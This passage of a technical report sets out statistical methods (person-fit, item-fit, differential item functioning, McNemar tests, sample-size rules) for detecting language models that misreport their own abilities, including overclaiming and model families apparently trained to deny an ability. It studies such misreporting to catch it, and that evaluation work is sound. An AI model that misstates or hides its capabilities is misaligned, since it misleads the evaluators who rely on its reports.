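Sijtsma and Meijer recommend testing a chosen group directly when the analyst has a specific suspicion. Otherwise, they suggest running a statistic on whole rows first, then looking for the misfit within flagged rows, using several group sizes. *Testing hypotheses about the person-response function in person-fit analysis* (Emons, Sijtsma and Meijer, 2004) develops tests for particular parts of the person response function. *Global, local and graphical person-fit analysis using person response functions* (Emons, Sijtsma and Meijer, 2005) combines the steps into one procedure. The procedure flags a row with U3, draws a smoothed person response function in which each point averages the answers to questions of similar difficulty, and then tests the part of the curve that looks wrong.

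The graph helps the analyst spot unexpected patterns, but a group chosen from the graph needs a stricter final test. That test has to correct for every comparison the analyst would have been willing to make, including those with other group sizes. Alternatively, the evaluator can collect new reports on the suspicious group and test only those.

Sijtsma and Meijer also consider a trend test, which checks whether the success rate falls overall as questions get harder. In their example of eight groups of ten questions, the rate rises from 0.2 in the easiest group to 0.6 in the next. It then falls to 0.3 for three groups, drops to 0.1 and climbs back to 0.4 by the hardest group. The test finds no significant trend, which they take as evidence of aberrant answers. This evidence is weak, because the test can also miss a real trend when there is too little data. The hypergeometric test on the first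 two groups gives a probability of 0.085, so even a tripling of the success rate doesn't clearly identify a misfitting group here.

### Asking about one prompt many times

A language model can answer the same question many times without remembering its earlier answers, which a human test taker can't do. Suppose that in 20 separate conversations, an evaluator asks the model in set A about the easiest prompt and gets two yeses. The report rate is 10%, compared with a predicted 90.5%. If each answer were an independent draw with a 90.5% chance of a yes, the probability of two or fewer yeses would be far below one in a billion.

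That calculation tests the wrong hypothesis, though. The Rasch probability of 0.905 describes how often models of this ability say yes to prompts of this difficulty, not how often each model says yes to each prompt. A model could always say yes to nine of ten such prompts and always say no to the tenth, and a single answer to each prompt would still fit the Rasch model. Repeated answers therefore measure the gap between the report rate and the prediction, but they can't show whether such a gap is unusual.

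To find out, the analyst has to know how much models normally differ from the prediction on single prompts. A simple way to include this variation is to write the report rate r in logits and add a deviation e for each combination of model and prompt:

ln(r / (1 − r)) = θ − b + e

Suppose e is normally distributed with a standard deviation, σ, of 1 logit. A rate of 10% is −2.20 logits and the prediction is 2.25 logits, so the rate is 4.45 logits, or 4.45 standard deviations, below the prediction.

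The observed rate also has sampling error, with a variance in logits of about 1/(k r(1 − r)) for k independent repeats. With 20 repeats, this variance is 0.56, so the total standard deviation is √(1 + 0.56) ≈ 1.25. The table shows how many standard deviations the gap spans for different spreads and numbers of repeats, ignoring any error in θ and b.

| Normal spread σ | 20 repeats | 100 repeats | Unlimited repeats |
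|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 logits | 5.0 | 7.4 | 8.9 |
| 1 logit | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| 2 logits | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

With 100 prompts, the Bonferroni cutoff for a one-sided test is 3.29 standard deviations. If the spread of models around the prediction is 1 logit, 20 repeats are enough to flag the prompt, but if it is 2 logits, no number of repeats is enough, because models often differ from the prediction by that much.

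The analyst can estimate σ by repeating the self-report questions with the reference models too. For example, if the gaps between their rates and the predictions, in logits, have a variance of 1.56 and sampling error accounts for 0.56, the remaining variance is 1, so σ is 1 logit. Moran and Whiting asked a few of their models each question 20 times, and similar data from more models would give a usable estimate. When a model never says yes, the logit of its rate is infinite, so the analyst can add 0.5 to both the yes and no counts. The logit for 0 yes answers out of 20 is then ln(0.5/20.5), or −3.7.

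A normal distribution probably understates how often large gaps occur, since a quirk in how a model handles letters could produce a very large gap on a few prompts and none elsewhere. Comparing the gap with the actual gaps of the reference models is safer, but with 50 reference models, the lowest possible p-value on one prompt is 1/51, or about 0.02. Combining gaps across prompts lowers this limit only if gaps from honest models have a similar distribution on all of them.

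When a model's temperature (the setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words) is zero, it nearly always gives the same answer to the same input, so the evaluator learns little more from 20 noes than from one. Rewording the question can produce some variation, but the rate then measures how sensitive the report is to wording. The evaluator would also have to use the same set of wordings for every prompt and every reference model.

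### Choosing how many false flags to accept

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than a search needs, because an evaluator who plans to check each flagged prompt can tolerate some false flags, as long as they don't make up most of the list. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false flags among all flags, and Benjamini and Hochberg introduced the usual procedure for controlling it in 1995. The evaluator orders the m p-values from lowest to highest and finds the last one that is no higher than iq/m, where i is its position and q is the acceptable rate, then flags that prompt and all those before it.

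Suppose an evaluator tests 100 prompts with q = 0.10, and the five lowest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0011, 0.0019, 0.0035 and 0.012. The first five limits are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004 and 0.005, so the procedure flags four prompts, provided no later p-value falls below its own limit. The Bonferroni correction at the 5% level would flag only the first.

This procedure doesn't help with single yes-or-no answers. If no answer in the row has a predicted probability below 0.095, the procedure would flag none of them unless at least 96 of the 100 were equally surprising. It is useful for report rates and for groups of prompts, where p-values can be much lower.

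The procedure also assumes that the tests are independent or positively related. Tests of prompts about the same piece of code are probably positively related, but tests that share an ability estimate can be related in more complicated ways. A stricter version that allows any kind of dependence divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 5.2 for 100 prompts.

No correction can make up for wrong p-values. If the evaluator assumes a spread of 1 logit and the true spread is 2, a cutoff of 3.29 times the assumed spread will flag one honest prompt in 20 instead of one in 2,000. On 100 honest prompts, the evaluator would expect almost no false flags but get about five. Even with correct p-values, a true discovery is only a report that departs from the prediction, and that report may still be accurate.

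An evaluator may want to screen the prompts first to reduce the number of answers needed. Asking about 1,000 prompts 20 times each takes 20,000 answers. The evaluator could instead ask about each prompt once, choose the 100 with the most surprising answers and ask about those 20 more times, which takes 3,000. If the 1,000 prompts have the same mix of difficulties as the example, an honest model with an ability of 0 would give about 93 unexpected answers to prompts at least 1.25 logits from its ability. Choosing 100 prompts would therefore cover most of the clearly surprising answers. A prompt to which the model answers "yes" only 10% of the time has a 90% chance of producing a "no" in the first round.

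The second round should use only new answers, because the evaluator chose the prompts for their odd first answers. The correction for multiple testing should still count all 1,000 prompts, because new answers only remove the effect of chance in the first ones. The first round also favours prompts on which the model has a stable but honest quirk, which will show up again in every repeat.

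## Finding prompts that many models misreport

If many models misreport their ability on the same prompt, an evaluator can pool their answers and get much stronger evidence than one model's yes or no. Item-fit statistics do this using the columns of the response matrix. They can show that the answers to a prompt are unusual, but the cause may be a wrong answer key, a poor translation or a trap in the task.

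### Item infit and outfit

The analyst can also calculate infit and outfit for a prompt by adding up the same squared residuals over all the models that answered it. *Fit Analysis* (Wright and Stone, 1999) gives the example of a person who fails a question 2.7 logits below their ability, which produces a squared standardised residual of exp(2.7), or 14.9. If 40 models answered a prompt, one such answer would raise the prompt's outfit by about 0.37.

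Suppose 40 models, ten at each of four ability levels, report on two prompts that each have a difficulty of 0. One prompt is ordinary, and the other contains a trap that mostly the stronger models detect.

| Ability θ | Predicted yeses out of 10 | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 6 |
| −0.5 | 3.8 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 6 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 8.2 | 8 | 3 |
| Infit | | 1.04 | 1.88 |
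| Outfit | | 1.05 | 2.09 |

Both prompts get 20 yeses, so the Rasch model gives them the same difficulty, but their infit and outfit clearly differ. Wright and Stone's formulas give standard errors of about 0.16 for infit and 0.19 for outfit. The prompt with the trap would also fall outside the limits in *An Item Response Theory-Based Validation of the Vanderbilt Classroom Listening Assessment*, a study of a questionnaire for children with hearing loss. That study accepts infit between 0.75 and 1.33 and treats outfit above 2 as large enough to distort measurement.

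The evaluator can't tell from either statistic which reports are false. The strong models may be right to say no, in which case the weak models that say yes are probably overclaiming. An infit well below 1 means instead that the reports switch from no to yes more sharply than the IRT model predicts, as they would if most models applied a similar threshold.

Infit and outfit also miss the simplest kind of shared misreport, in which most AI models say they can do a task that few of them can do. An IRT model fitted to the reports gives the prompt a low difficulty estimate, and both statistics can stay close to 1. The overclaiming can be detected only by comparing the reports with measured results.

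### Grouping models by total score

Other item-fit statistics sort test takers into groups and compare each group's success rate with the predicted rate. According to *Model fit*, a chapter of an online book, an older statistic called Q₁ uses ten groups based on estimated ability. However, those estimates come from the same IRT model that the analyst is testing. Orlando and Thissen avoided this problem in 2000 by grouping test takers by their total score, which doesn't depend on the IRT model. Their statistic is called S-X²:

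S-X² = Σ N(O − E)² / (E(1 − E))

For self-reports, the total score is the number of prompts a model answers yes to. N is the number of models with a given total, O is the share of them that answered yes to the tested prompt, and E is the share that the IRT model predicts. The sum leaves out models that answered yes to every prompt or to none, because their totals determine all their answers.

To find E, the analyst calculates the probability of each combination of yes answers that gives a particular total. Suppose three prompts have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. Among AI models that say yes to exactly one of them, the Rasch model predicts that 67% will say yes to the easiest, 24% to the middle one and 9% to the hardest, whatever the AI models' abilities. Under the 2PL, these shares depend on ability, so the analyst has to average them over the distribution of abilities.

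If a prompt fits, its S-X² follows a chi-square distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of groups minus the number of parameters estimated for the prompt. With the example's four ability levels as score groups, S-X² is about 0.1 for the ordinary prompt and 32.4 for the prompt with a trap. With three degrees of freedom, the probability of a value of at least 32.4 is below one in a million if the prompt fits.

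S-X² can detect any difference in the shape of the curve, including a plateau that infit and outfit might average away, but its results depend on choices that seem minor. Kim and Lee (2023), in *Illustration of Factors Affecting Performance of the S−X2 Item-Fit Index*, compared the methods that two common programs use on a large-scale exam. The R package mirt includes the tested question in the total score, while flexMIRT leaves it out. At the 5% level, mirt's method flagged 10 questions and flexMIRT's flagged 18, with 8 in common. For another question, two ways of merging sparse groups gave p-values of 0.044 and 0.058.

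This is a bigger problem with language models. If 40 models answer 1,000 prompts, few will have the same total score, so the analyst has to merge nearly all the groups into a few bands.

### Evidence from flawed benchmark questions

Statistics of this kind find flawed questions in language-model benchmarks. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to look for wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks with 20,986 questions. In four of the benchmarks, the model judges which of several responses is best, and the other three contain factual multiple-choice questions.

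They used an IRT model with four parameters per question, which adds a floor and a ceiling to the 2PL curve. The ceiling is the success rate of an arbitrarily strong model. For each question, they fitted one curve with a ceiling of 1, which rises with ability, and another with a ceiling of 0, which falls. If the falling curve fits better, stronger models are less likely to give the answer marked correct, so the answer key may be wrong.

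Of the 200 questions with the strongest evidence for a falling curve, 95% had wrong keys, not counting questions with no single best answer. Counting how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the key reached 91.5%, so IRT added only a few percentage points. Ranking questions by lowest 2PL discrimination reached 72.5%.

GPT-5.4 made the judgements behind these percentages after reading strong models' arguments for and against each key, so its labels are not independent of those models' disagreement with the key. Removing GPT-5.4's own answers barely changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out biases it shares with the other models. The method also flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions whose keys Land and Bikel assume are correct. On those six, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones agreed on a plausible wrong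 answer.

Simpler statistics can help too. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) proved that under the Rasch model, success on any question must correlate positively with the total score. They flagged questions that broke this rule or had unusually low correlations with other questions. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed that up to 84% of the flagged questions had flaws, such as ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys or faulty grading. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, no single statistic found all the known invalid questions.

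A sound question can still misfit if answering it takes more than one ability. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) gives an example from BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes. A question about a grandfather and grandson booking an Uber tests age bias, but it also requires the model to keep track of who is who.

These studies applied the statistics to benchmark answers, and nobody has shown that they also find misreported abilities. They can still help an evaluator check the measured results for errors, such as a wrong answer key. If the key is wrong, a strong model can truthfully say it can do the task, give the right answer and be marked wrong. The evaluator would then record an overclaim, and if this happened to several strong models, it would look like a shared misreport.

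Memorised keys can cause the opposite error. If a model succeeds only because it has memorised the key, its honest "no" will look like an underclaim. Land and Bikel found that one reward model (a model that scores other models' responses) agreed with 78% of the wrong keys they detected in preference tasks, compared with 38% for similar models. They suspect it saw benchmark data in training or was over-optimised for benchmarks.

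### Comparing families of models

One developer's models may share some misreports, for example because the developer trained them all to deny a certain ability. The evaluator can look for these using tests for differential item functioning (DIF), which compare two groups at equal ability. The Mantel–Haenszel test sorts models into bands by total score and compares the two groups within each band. In this invented example, 20 models from family A and 20 other models report on one prompt.

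| Total number of yeses | Family A: yes | Family A: no | Others: yes | Others: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Middle | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| High | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The common odds ratio combines the bands:

α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

A and B are the numbers of yeses and noes from family A in a band, C and D are the same counts for the other models, and N is the number of models in the band. α is 3.54/1.04, or 3.4, so the odds of a yes are about 3.4 times as high in family A as among other models that claim about as much overall. A value of 1 would mean no DIF.

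Testing organisations usually convert this ratio to Δ = −2.35 ln(α). *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) lists the common categories: negligible if Δ is below 1 in size, moderate from 1 to 1.5, and large from 1.5, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.89. The example's Δ of −2.9 is well into the large category, but the Mantel–Haenszel test gives a p-value of 0.19 because, with 40 models, even a large difference on one prompt can easily arise by chance.

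*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the safety benchmark HarmBench, applies this method to groups of language models, again using three ability bands. To set a cutoff, it repeatedly simulates data without DIF, records each simulation's largest statistic across all prompts, and takes the 95th percentile of those maxima. This limits the chance of falsely flagging even one prompt in the whole set.

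The odds ratio can miss DIF that changes direction. Suppose that in the low band, six of eight models in family A say yes, compared with two of eight others, and that in the high band these numbers are reversed. α is then exactly 1. Logistic regression can detect this pattern:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃SG

P is the probability of a yes, S is the model's total score, and G is 1 for family A and 0 for the others. If β₃ is zero, β₂ measures a constant difference between the groups. Otherwise, the difference changes with the total score.

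DIF in the reports alone doesn't show that family A misreports, because its models may be better at the task. The analyst should therefore run the same test on the measured results, grouping models by their total successes. If family A answers yes more often than comparable models but succeeds no more often, its reports on that prompt are probably inflated. In the test on the reports, grouping models by their total yeses removes the effect of any general tendency of the family to overclaim.

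### Choosing anchor prompts

Total scores can mislead if many of their prompts have DIF. Analysts therefore often match models on anchor prompts, which they believe behave the same way in both groups. The choice of anchors matters a lot when DIF is common.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* used anchors to compare MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems in English, with its translations into ten other languages. The researchers estimated the problems' difficulties in each language from the answers of 102 models. As anchors they chose the 63 problems whose difficulty rank changed least across languages, and used them to remove the overall difference in difficulty between each language and English. On average, 48.3% of the other 187 problems showed significant DIF (range 34% to 63%). The average shift was 1.14 logits.

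This rate describes the less stable three-quarters of the problems. Even if none of the anchors had DIF, about 36% of all 250 problems would have it. A random choice of 63 anchors would then include about 23 problems with DIF.

When so many prompts have DIF, the data can't show which ones have shifted. Suppose family A is 2 logits more willing to say yes on half the prompts and behaves like other models on the rest. The size and direction of the measured DIF depend on which prompts are used as anchors. If the anchors all come from the shifted half, family A will appear 2 logits less willing to say yes on the other half.

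| Anchor prompts | Estimated shift, first half | Estimated shift, second half |
|---|---|---|
| Second half only | +2 | 0 |
| All prompts | +1 | −1 |
| First half only | 0 | −2 |

The evaluator could conclude that family A overclaims on half the prompts, underclaims on the other half, or does some of each. The reports fit all three conclusions equally well.

A common remedy is to remove flagged prompts from the anchors and repeat the analysis until the list stops changing. This works best when only a minority of prompts have DIF. When nearly half do, the first round can flag the wrong prompts, and later rounds may preserve the mistake. Land and Bikel similarly estimated the models' abilities only from questions that broadly agreed with the overall ranking of models. This raised the precision among their top 200 questions from 92% to 95%, but they had to exclude only about 15% of the questions.

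For self-reports, the evaluator can choose anchors using information from outside the report matrix. Good anchors would be prompts that both families attempted many times and on which their reports matched their success rates.

### Comparing reports with results on the same prompt

The evaluator may also want to know whether models in general overclaim on a particular prompt. Running an ordinary DIF test with the reports and the results as the two groups would violate the test's assumption that the groups are independent, because the same models appear in both.

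McNemar's test for paired data uses only the models whose report and result disagree. Suppose 8 of 40 models overclaim on a prompt and none underclaim, while 16 say yes and succeed and 16 say no and fail. A test that ignores the pairing would compare 24 yeses with 16 successes and give a p-value of 0.07. But if overclaims and underclaims were equally likely, the chance of all eight mismatches being the same kind would be 2/256, or 0.008.

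On another prompt, 14 of the 40 models overclaim and 2 underclaim. The exact McNemar test adds the probabilities of 14, 15 and 16 overclaims among 16 mismatches and doubles the sum to allow for either direction:

p = 2 × (120 + 16 + 1) / 65,536 = 0.004

Fourteen overclaims among 16 mismatches is good evidence that models overclaim on the prompt, but they may overclaim just as much on every other prompt. If overclaims outnumber underclaims by 3 to 1 across the set, each mismatch has a 75% chance of being an overclaim. The probability of 14 or more overclaims among 16 mismatches is then 0.20, so the prompt is ordinary. In a DIF test, the analyst likewise removes the general shift before looking for unusual prompts.

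McNemar's test would not flag a prompt with eight overclaims and eight underclaims. But if 75% of mismatches are usually overclaims, the probability of eight or fewer among 16 is 0.027. Models either overclaim less often than usual on this prompt or underclaim more often.

If reports and results both follow the Rasch model, the 3-to-1 ratio applies to easy and hard prompts alike because difficulty cancels out. For a model with ability θ and claimed ability φ, the odds that a mismatch is an overclaim are exp(φ − θ + s), where s is the prompt's own shift. A ratio of 3 to 1 corresponds to a general shift, φ − θ, of ln(3), or about 1.1 logits.

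If models apply a sharp threshold when they report, difficulty no longer cancels out. Suppose reports change twice as fast with difficulty as results do, and models have no general tendency to overclaim. Overclaims will then outnumber underclaims by about 7 to 1 (exp(2)) on a prompt 2 logits below a model's ability, and the ratio will reverse on a prompt 2 logits above it. The analyst should therefore compare prompts of similar difficulty or also estimate how sharp the threshold is.

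Models also differ in how much they overclaim, so the models that happen to mismatch on a prompt may not have the average ratio. A random-effects model allows for this:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b + R(δ + u + s)

R is 1 for a report and 0 for a result, and δ is the average overclaim in logits. The terms u and s are how far one AI model and one prompt, respectively, depart from that average. The analyst assumes u and s each follow a normal distribution around zero and estimates how widely they vary. This statistical model can also use repeated reports and attempts, and its estimate of u accounts for different prompts being answered by different sets of AI models.

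Those sets can differ a lot when some models refuse to answer. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models personality and moral questionnaires, allowing up to five attempts at each question. Even so, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave no valid answer to 1.94% of the questions, and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave none to 37.81%. Under McNemar's test, each missing answer removes that model from the comparison on that prompt.

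Neither method should count near-copies of one model as independent evidence. If most of the 14 overclaims come from variants of the same base model, the p-value is much too small. Land and Bikel left out models so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers with a correlation of 0.8 or more, but they still consider the effective number of models to be below 114.

The random-effects model also pulls uncertain estimates towards zero, which helps the evaluator rank prompts. For the prompt with 14 overclaims and 2 underclaims, the raw estimate of s is ln(14/2) − ln(3), or 0.85 logits, with a standard error of about 0.76. If s has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, this estimate shrinks to about 0.26. For the prompt with eight of each, the raw estimate of −1.10, with a standard error of 0.5, shrinks to −0.55. The evaluator should check the evenly split prompt first because its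 estimate is farther from zero.

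## How many models and prompts are needed

An evaluator who collects reports from 30 models on 1,000 prompts has 1,000 reports for estimating each model's ability but only 30 for estimating each prompt's difficulty. Adding prompts can't make up for a shortage of models, because each prompt's difficulty would still be estimated from 30 reports. Psychometricians developed most fit statistics for human exams, which usually have the opposite shape, with thousands of test takers and a few dozen questions.

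### How much each answer adds

Fisher information measures how precisely data determine an unknown number. Under the Rasch model, an answer with a predicted probability P contributes P(1 − P), and the standard error of an estimate is:

SE = 1 / √(Σ P(1 − P))

The sum runs over the models that answered the prompt when the formula is used for a prompt's difficulty, and over the prompts the model answered when it is used for a model's ability. An answer adds 0.25 to the sum when both outcomes are equally likely, but only 0.09 when one has a probability of 90%. The table applies to both difficulty and ability.

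| Number of answers | Standard error at P = 0.5 | Standard error at P = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 1.49 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 500 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

With 30 models, the estimated difficulty of a prompt therefore has a standard error of at least 0.37 logits, and 20 well-matched prompts give an ability estimate with a standard error of 0.45. These are best cases, because in practice the analyst has to estimate both abilities and difficulties, and related models are not independent test takers. Prompts with the mix of difficulties in the ten-prompt example are less informative than well-matched ones, so it would take about 29 of them to reach 0.45.

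Halving a standard error takes four times as many answers. The simulations in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* followed this rule closely. Errors in difficulty and discrimination shrank with the square root of the number of models, and errors in ability shrank with the square root of the number of prompts.

A prompt whose difficulty equals the model's ability is the best for measuring that ability but the worst for detecting misfit, because a yes and a no are equally likely and neither changes l_z. A prompt contributes most to the variance of l_z when its difficulty is about 2.4 logits from the model's ability, where the predicted probability of a yes is 92% or 8%. If 30 reference models have the same ability as the model being tested, the standard error of such a prompt's difficulty is 0.66 logits. Person-fit statistics therefore depend most on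 the prompts whose difficulties are least certain.

### When an error changes a flag

Errors of this size can create or remove a flag. Set B in the ten-prompt example has an l_z of −1.78, just past the 5% cutoff of −1.645, mainly because the model denies being able to do the two easiest tasks. Suppose the difficulty of prompt 1 is estimated from 30 models that each have a 90% chance of saying yes, so its standard error is 0.61. If the prompt is really 0.61 harder than estimated, the probability of the denial rises from 0.10 to 0.16 and l_z becomes −1.38, which removes the flag. If the prompt is 0.61 easier, the probability falls to 0.05 and l_z becomes −2.22.

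Errors in the estimated difficulties of prompts add up in l_z rather than cancel out. An honest model's reports follow the true difficulties, so they look slightly out of order when compared with the estimated ones. Each prompt lowers the expected value of l_z a little, and the total shift grows with the square root of the number of prompts.

For example, suppose the reference models all have the same ability as the tested model, and the prompts have the same mix of difficulties as the example. The analyst estimates each prompt's difficulty from its share of yeses, after adding 0.5 to both the yes and no counts. With 30 reference models, an honest model's l_z averages about −0.4 on 100 prompts and −0.9 on 500, when it should average zero. The 5% cutoff then flags about 13% of honest models on 100 prompts and 25% on 500. With 100 reference models, these rates fall to about 7% and 9%. Setting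 the cutoff with simulations that include the errors in the difficulty estimates would bring the false-positive rate back to 5%, but would also make real misreports harder to detect.

### Minimum samples for the Rasch model

Guidance on human tests often recommends at least 30 test takers for the Rasch model. *Sample Size and Item Calibration Stability* (Linacre, 1994) derives this minimum from the same standard errors. The lower end of each range in the table applies when the questions' difficulty matches the test takers' ability, and the upper end applies when most people get the questions right or most get them wrong.

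| Difficulty stable within | Confidence | Test takers needed | Recommended for most purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 logit | 95% | 16 to 36 | 30 |
| 1 logit | 99% | 27 to 61 | 50 |
| Half a logit | 95% | 64 to 144 | 100 |
| Half a logit | 99% | 108 to 243 | 150 |

Linacre recommends 250 test takers for high-stakes uses. Wright and Tennant, in *Sample Size Again*, set a slightly stricter requirement for precision within half a logit, recommending 200 test takers for 99% confidence. They add that 200 badly run tests are never as good as 50 well-run ones.

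Stability within one logit is enough for many exams because errors in difficulty partly cancel out in a person's score. Lunz and Bergstrom (1995), in *Item Recalibration and Stability*, re-estimated difficulties from as few as 30 candidates. The difficulties were quite unstable, yet no ability estimate moved by more than its standard error of 0.3 logits. An evaluator can't rely on this cancellation because a misreport concerns a particular prompt. On prompt 1, an error of one logit changes the probability of a denial from 0.10 to 0.22 or 0.04.

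Linacre also suggests having at least eight right and eight wrong answers to each question. A prompt that half the models accept meets this guideline with 16 models, but one that 90% accept needs about 80. With 30 models, the easiest prompts will usually have too few denials, and a denial would be most revealing on those prompts.

### Simulations of AI benchmarks

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested IRT on data shaped like AI benchmarks, which have many questions and few test takers, whose abilities may be skewed or clustered. They simulated response matrices under three IRT models, using item parameters and ability distributions from six benchmarks, and compared four estimation methods across 18,000 conditions: marginal maximum likelihood (the standard method for exams), Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a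 neural network.

The classical methods were sometimes too slow for large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable item parameters and model rankings when there were few models or their abilities weren't normally distributed. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) reports that 30 test takers gave poor estimates of item parameters in this study.

Bulut's own simulation seems more encouraging. The test takers are coding agents, each a language model paired with a scaffold, the program that supplies its tools, prompts and retries. Each simulated leaderboard had 27 or 54 agents (30% or 60% of the 90 possible pairs of 15 models and 6 scaffolds) attempting 200 or 500 tasks. Over 160 leaderboards, estimated and true values correlated at 0.99 for ability and 0.96 for difficulty.

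A correlation of 0.96 still allows sizeable errors on individual tasks. The difficulties had a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, so the typical error was about 0.4 logits, roughly what the formula gives for 30 test takers. Bulut also generated the data from the same Rasch-type IRT model that the analysis fitted, so real data would fit less well.

Accuracy also depends on the software. In simulations for *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), the Python package py-irt, which uses variational inference, was substantially less accurate than the other methods, including the R package mirt. The researchers left py-irt out of their analyses of real benchmarks.

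### Choosing between the Rasch model and the 2PL

The 2PL needs more models because it also estimates each prompt's discrimination. If abilities follow a standard normal distribution, the estimate of a discrimination of 1 on a prompt of average difficulty has a standard error of about 2.6/√N. That is 0.48 with 30 models, 0.26 with 100, 0.19 with 200 and 0.12 with 500. A common rule of thumb for human tests is 500 test takers.

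Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how unstable discrimination estimates are with real language models. They split their models into two random halves, fitted a 2PL to each, and picked the 25 questions with the highest discriminations in the first half. In the second half, those questions kept on average only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. Choosing the highest estimates favours questions whose discrimination was overestimated by chance. If a question perfectly separates the stronger models from the weaker ones, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite.

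Overestimating a prompt's discrimination can make an ordinary answer look very unlikely. Suppose a prompt's difficulty is 1.5 logits below a model's ability and its estimated discrimination is 3. Under the 2PL, the probability that the model answers "no" is then 0.011. If the true discrimination is 28% of the estimate, or 0.84, the probability is 0.22.

An evaluator who uses the Rasch model avoids this error but will find too many surprising answers on prompts that separate models poorly.

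Statistical criteria can disagree about which IRT model to use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the Akaike information criterion (AIC) selected the 2PL on all eight of their safety benchmarks, whereas the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) selected the Rasch model on seven. Both criteria weigh a model's fit, measured as twice its log-likelihood, against its number of parameters. AIC selects the 2PL over the Rasch model if it improves the fit by more than 2 points per extra discrimination parameter. With about 170 models tested, BIC requires more than 5.1. On TruthfulQA, the improvement was about 2.6 points per question, which is enough for AIC but not for BIC.

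On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repair tasks, Bulut found that the 2PL scored better on both criteria for 166 coding agents and 473 tasks. The two sets of ability estimates correlated at 0.995, so the choice barely affected the ranking of agents. The choice matters more for person fit, which depends on the predicted probability of each answer.

### Using priors when there are few models

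A prior is a distribution of plausible values that the analyst chooses before seeing the data. It pulls uncertain estimates towards ordinary values and has little effect on well-measured ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put a log-normal prior on discrimination and a normal prior on the intercept, which combines difficulty and discrimination. The discrimination of the top 25 questions fell to 68% of its value without the priors on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench, while most other estimates barely changed.

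Priors also give finite difficulties to prompts that every reference model accepts. Suppose the reference models all have an ability of 0, and the prior on difficulty is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If five models all say yes, the best estimate of the difficulty is −1.7, and a sixth model of the same ability has a 15% chance of saying no. If 30 models all say yes, the estimate is −3.1 and the chance is about 4.5%. So with only five reference models, a denial is not very surprising even if all five said yes.

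With so few models, the result also depends heavily on the prior. The analyst should repeat the analysis with a wider prior and a narrower one, and distrust any flag that disappears under either. A prior based on the features of each task could be more informative, but on SWE-bench Verified, the software project a task came from explained only 7% of the variation in difficulty.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes a Bayesian version of the Rasch model for AI benchmarks, with an added guessing parameter for multiple-choice questions. The researchers first check how closely each response matrix fits a single ordering of models and questions, and accept an inversion rate of at most 0.3. They then check that the estimation has converged. An analysis of only a few models can pass the convergence checks and still produce very uncertain difficulty estimates.

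### Getting more from each model

Asking the reference models the same question many times helps up to a point. Suppose the normal spread of report rates around the Rasch prediction, σ, is again 1 logit. If 30 models with abilities near a prompt's difficulty each answer once, the difficulty has a standard error of about 0.44. If each answers 20 times, the standard error falls to 0.21, about the same as with 140 models answering once each. More repeats could not lower it below 0.18, because averaging out the differences between models requires more models.

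Probabilities can also carry more information than right-or-wrong answers. The simulations in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* started with 100 models with right-or-wrong scores. Adding 50 models with probability scores improved the item parameters slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong scores. But adding a few models with right-or-wrong scores to 100 with probability scores made the item parameters less accurate, because the method gave the noisier right-or-wrong scores the same weight as the probabilities. The simulations assumed that both kinds of score have the same average, which might not be true of a model's stated chance of success.

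### Borrowing difficulties

An evaluator with only a few models can take prompt difficulties from a larger set of results and estimate only the abilities of the models under test. Bulut tried this on SWE-bench Verified by estimating task difficulties from about four-fifths of the agents and testing the remaining agents on a few tasks each. With 25 tasks chosen to match each agent's ability, the ability estimates correlated at 0.98 with those from all 500 tasks, compared with 0.95 for 25 random tasks.

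A search for misfit, however, still needs reports on prompts far from the model's ability, which a method that picks matched tasks would avoid.

Borrowed difficulties may not apply to the new data. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* compared 22 models on two MMLU leaderboards. One leaderboard recorded the probability each model gave to the correct option, and the other recorded whether the model's chosen answer was right. Data from the second leaderboard tended to give higher ability estimates, even with the same item parameters. Converting the probabilities into single answers removed much of the average difference, but the remaining differences varied in size and direction across models and subjects. Analysts who treat borrowed difficulties as exact will also get standard errors that are too small.

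An evaluator can use prompt difficulties taken from measured results to help test whether a model's self-reports match its predicted success, but would still need other models' self-reports to learn which reports are unusual.

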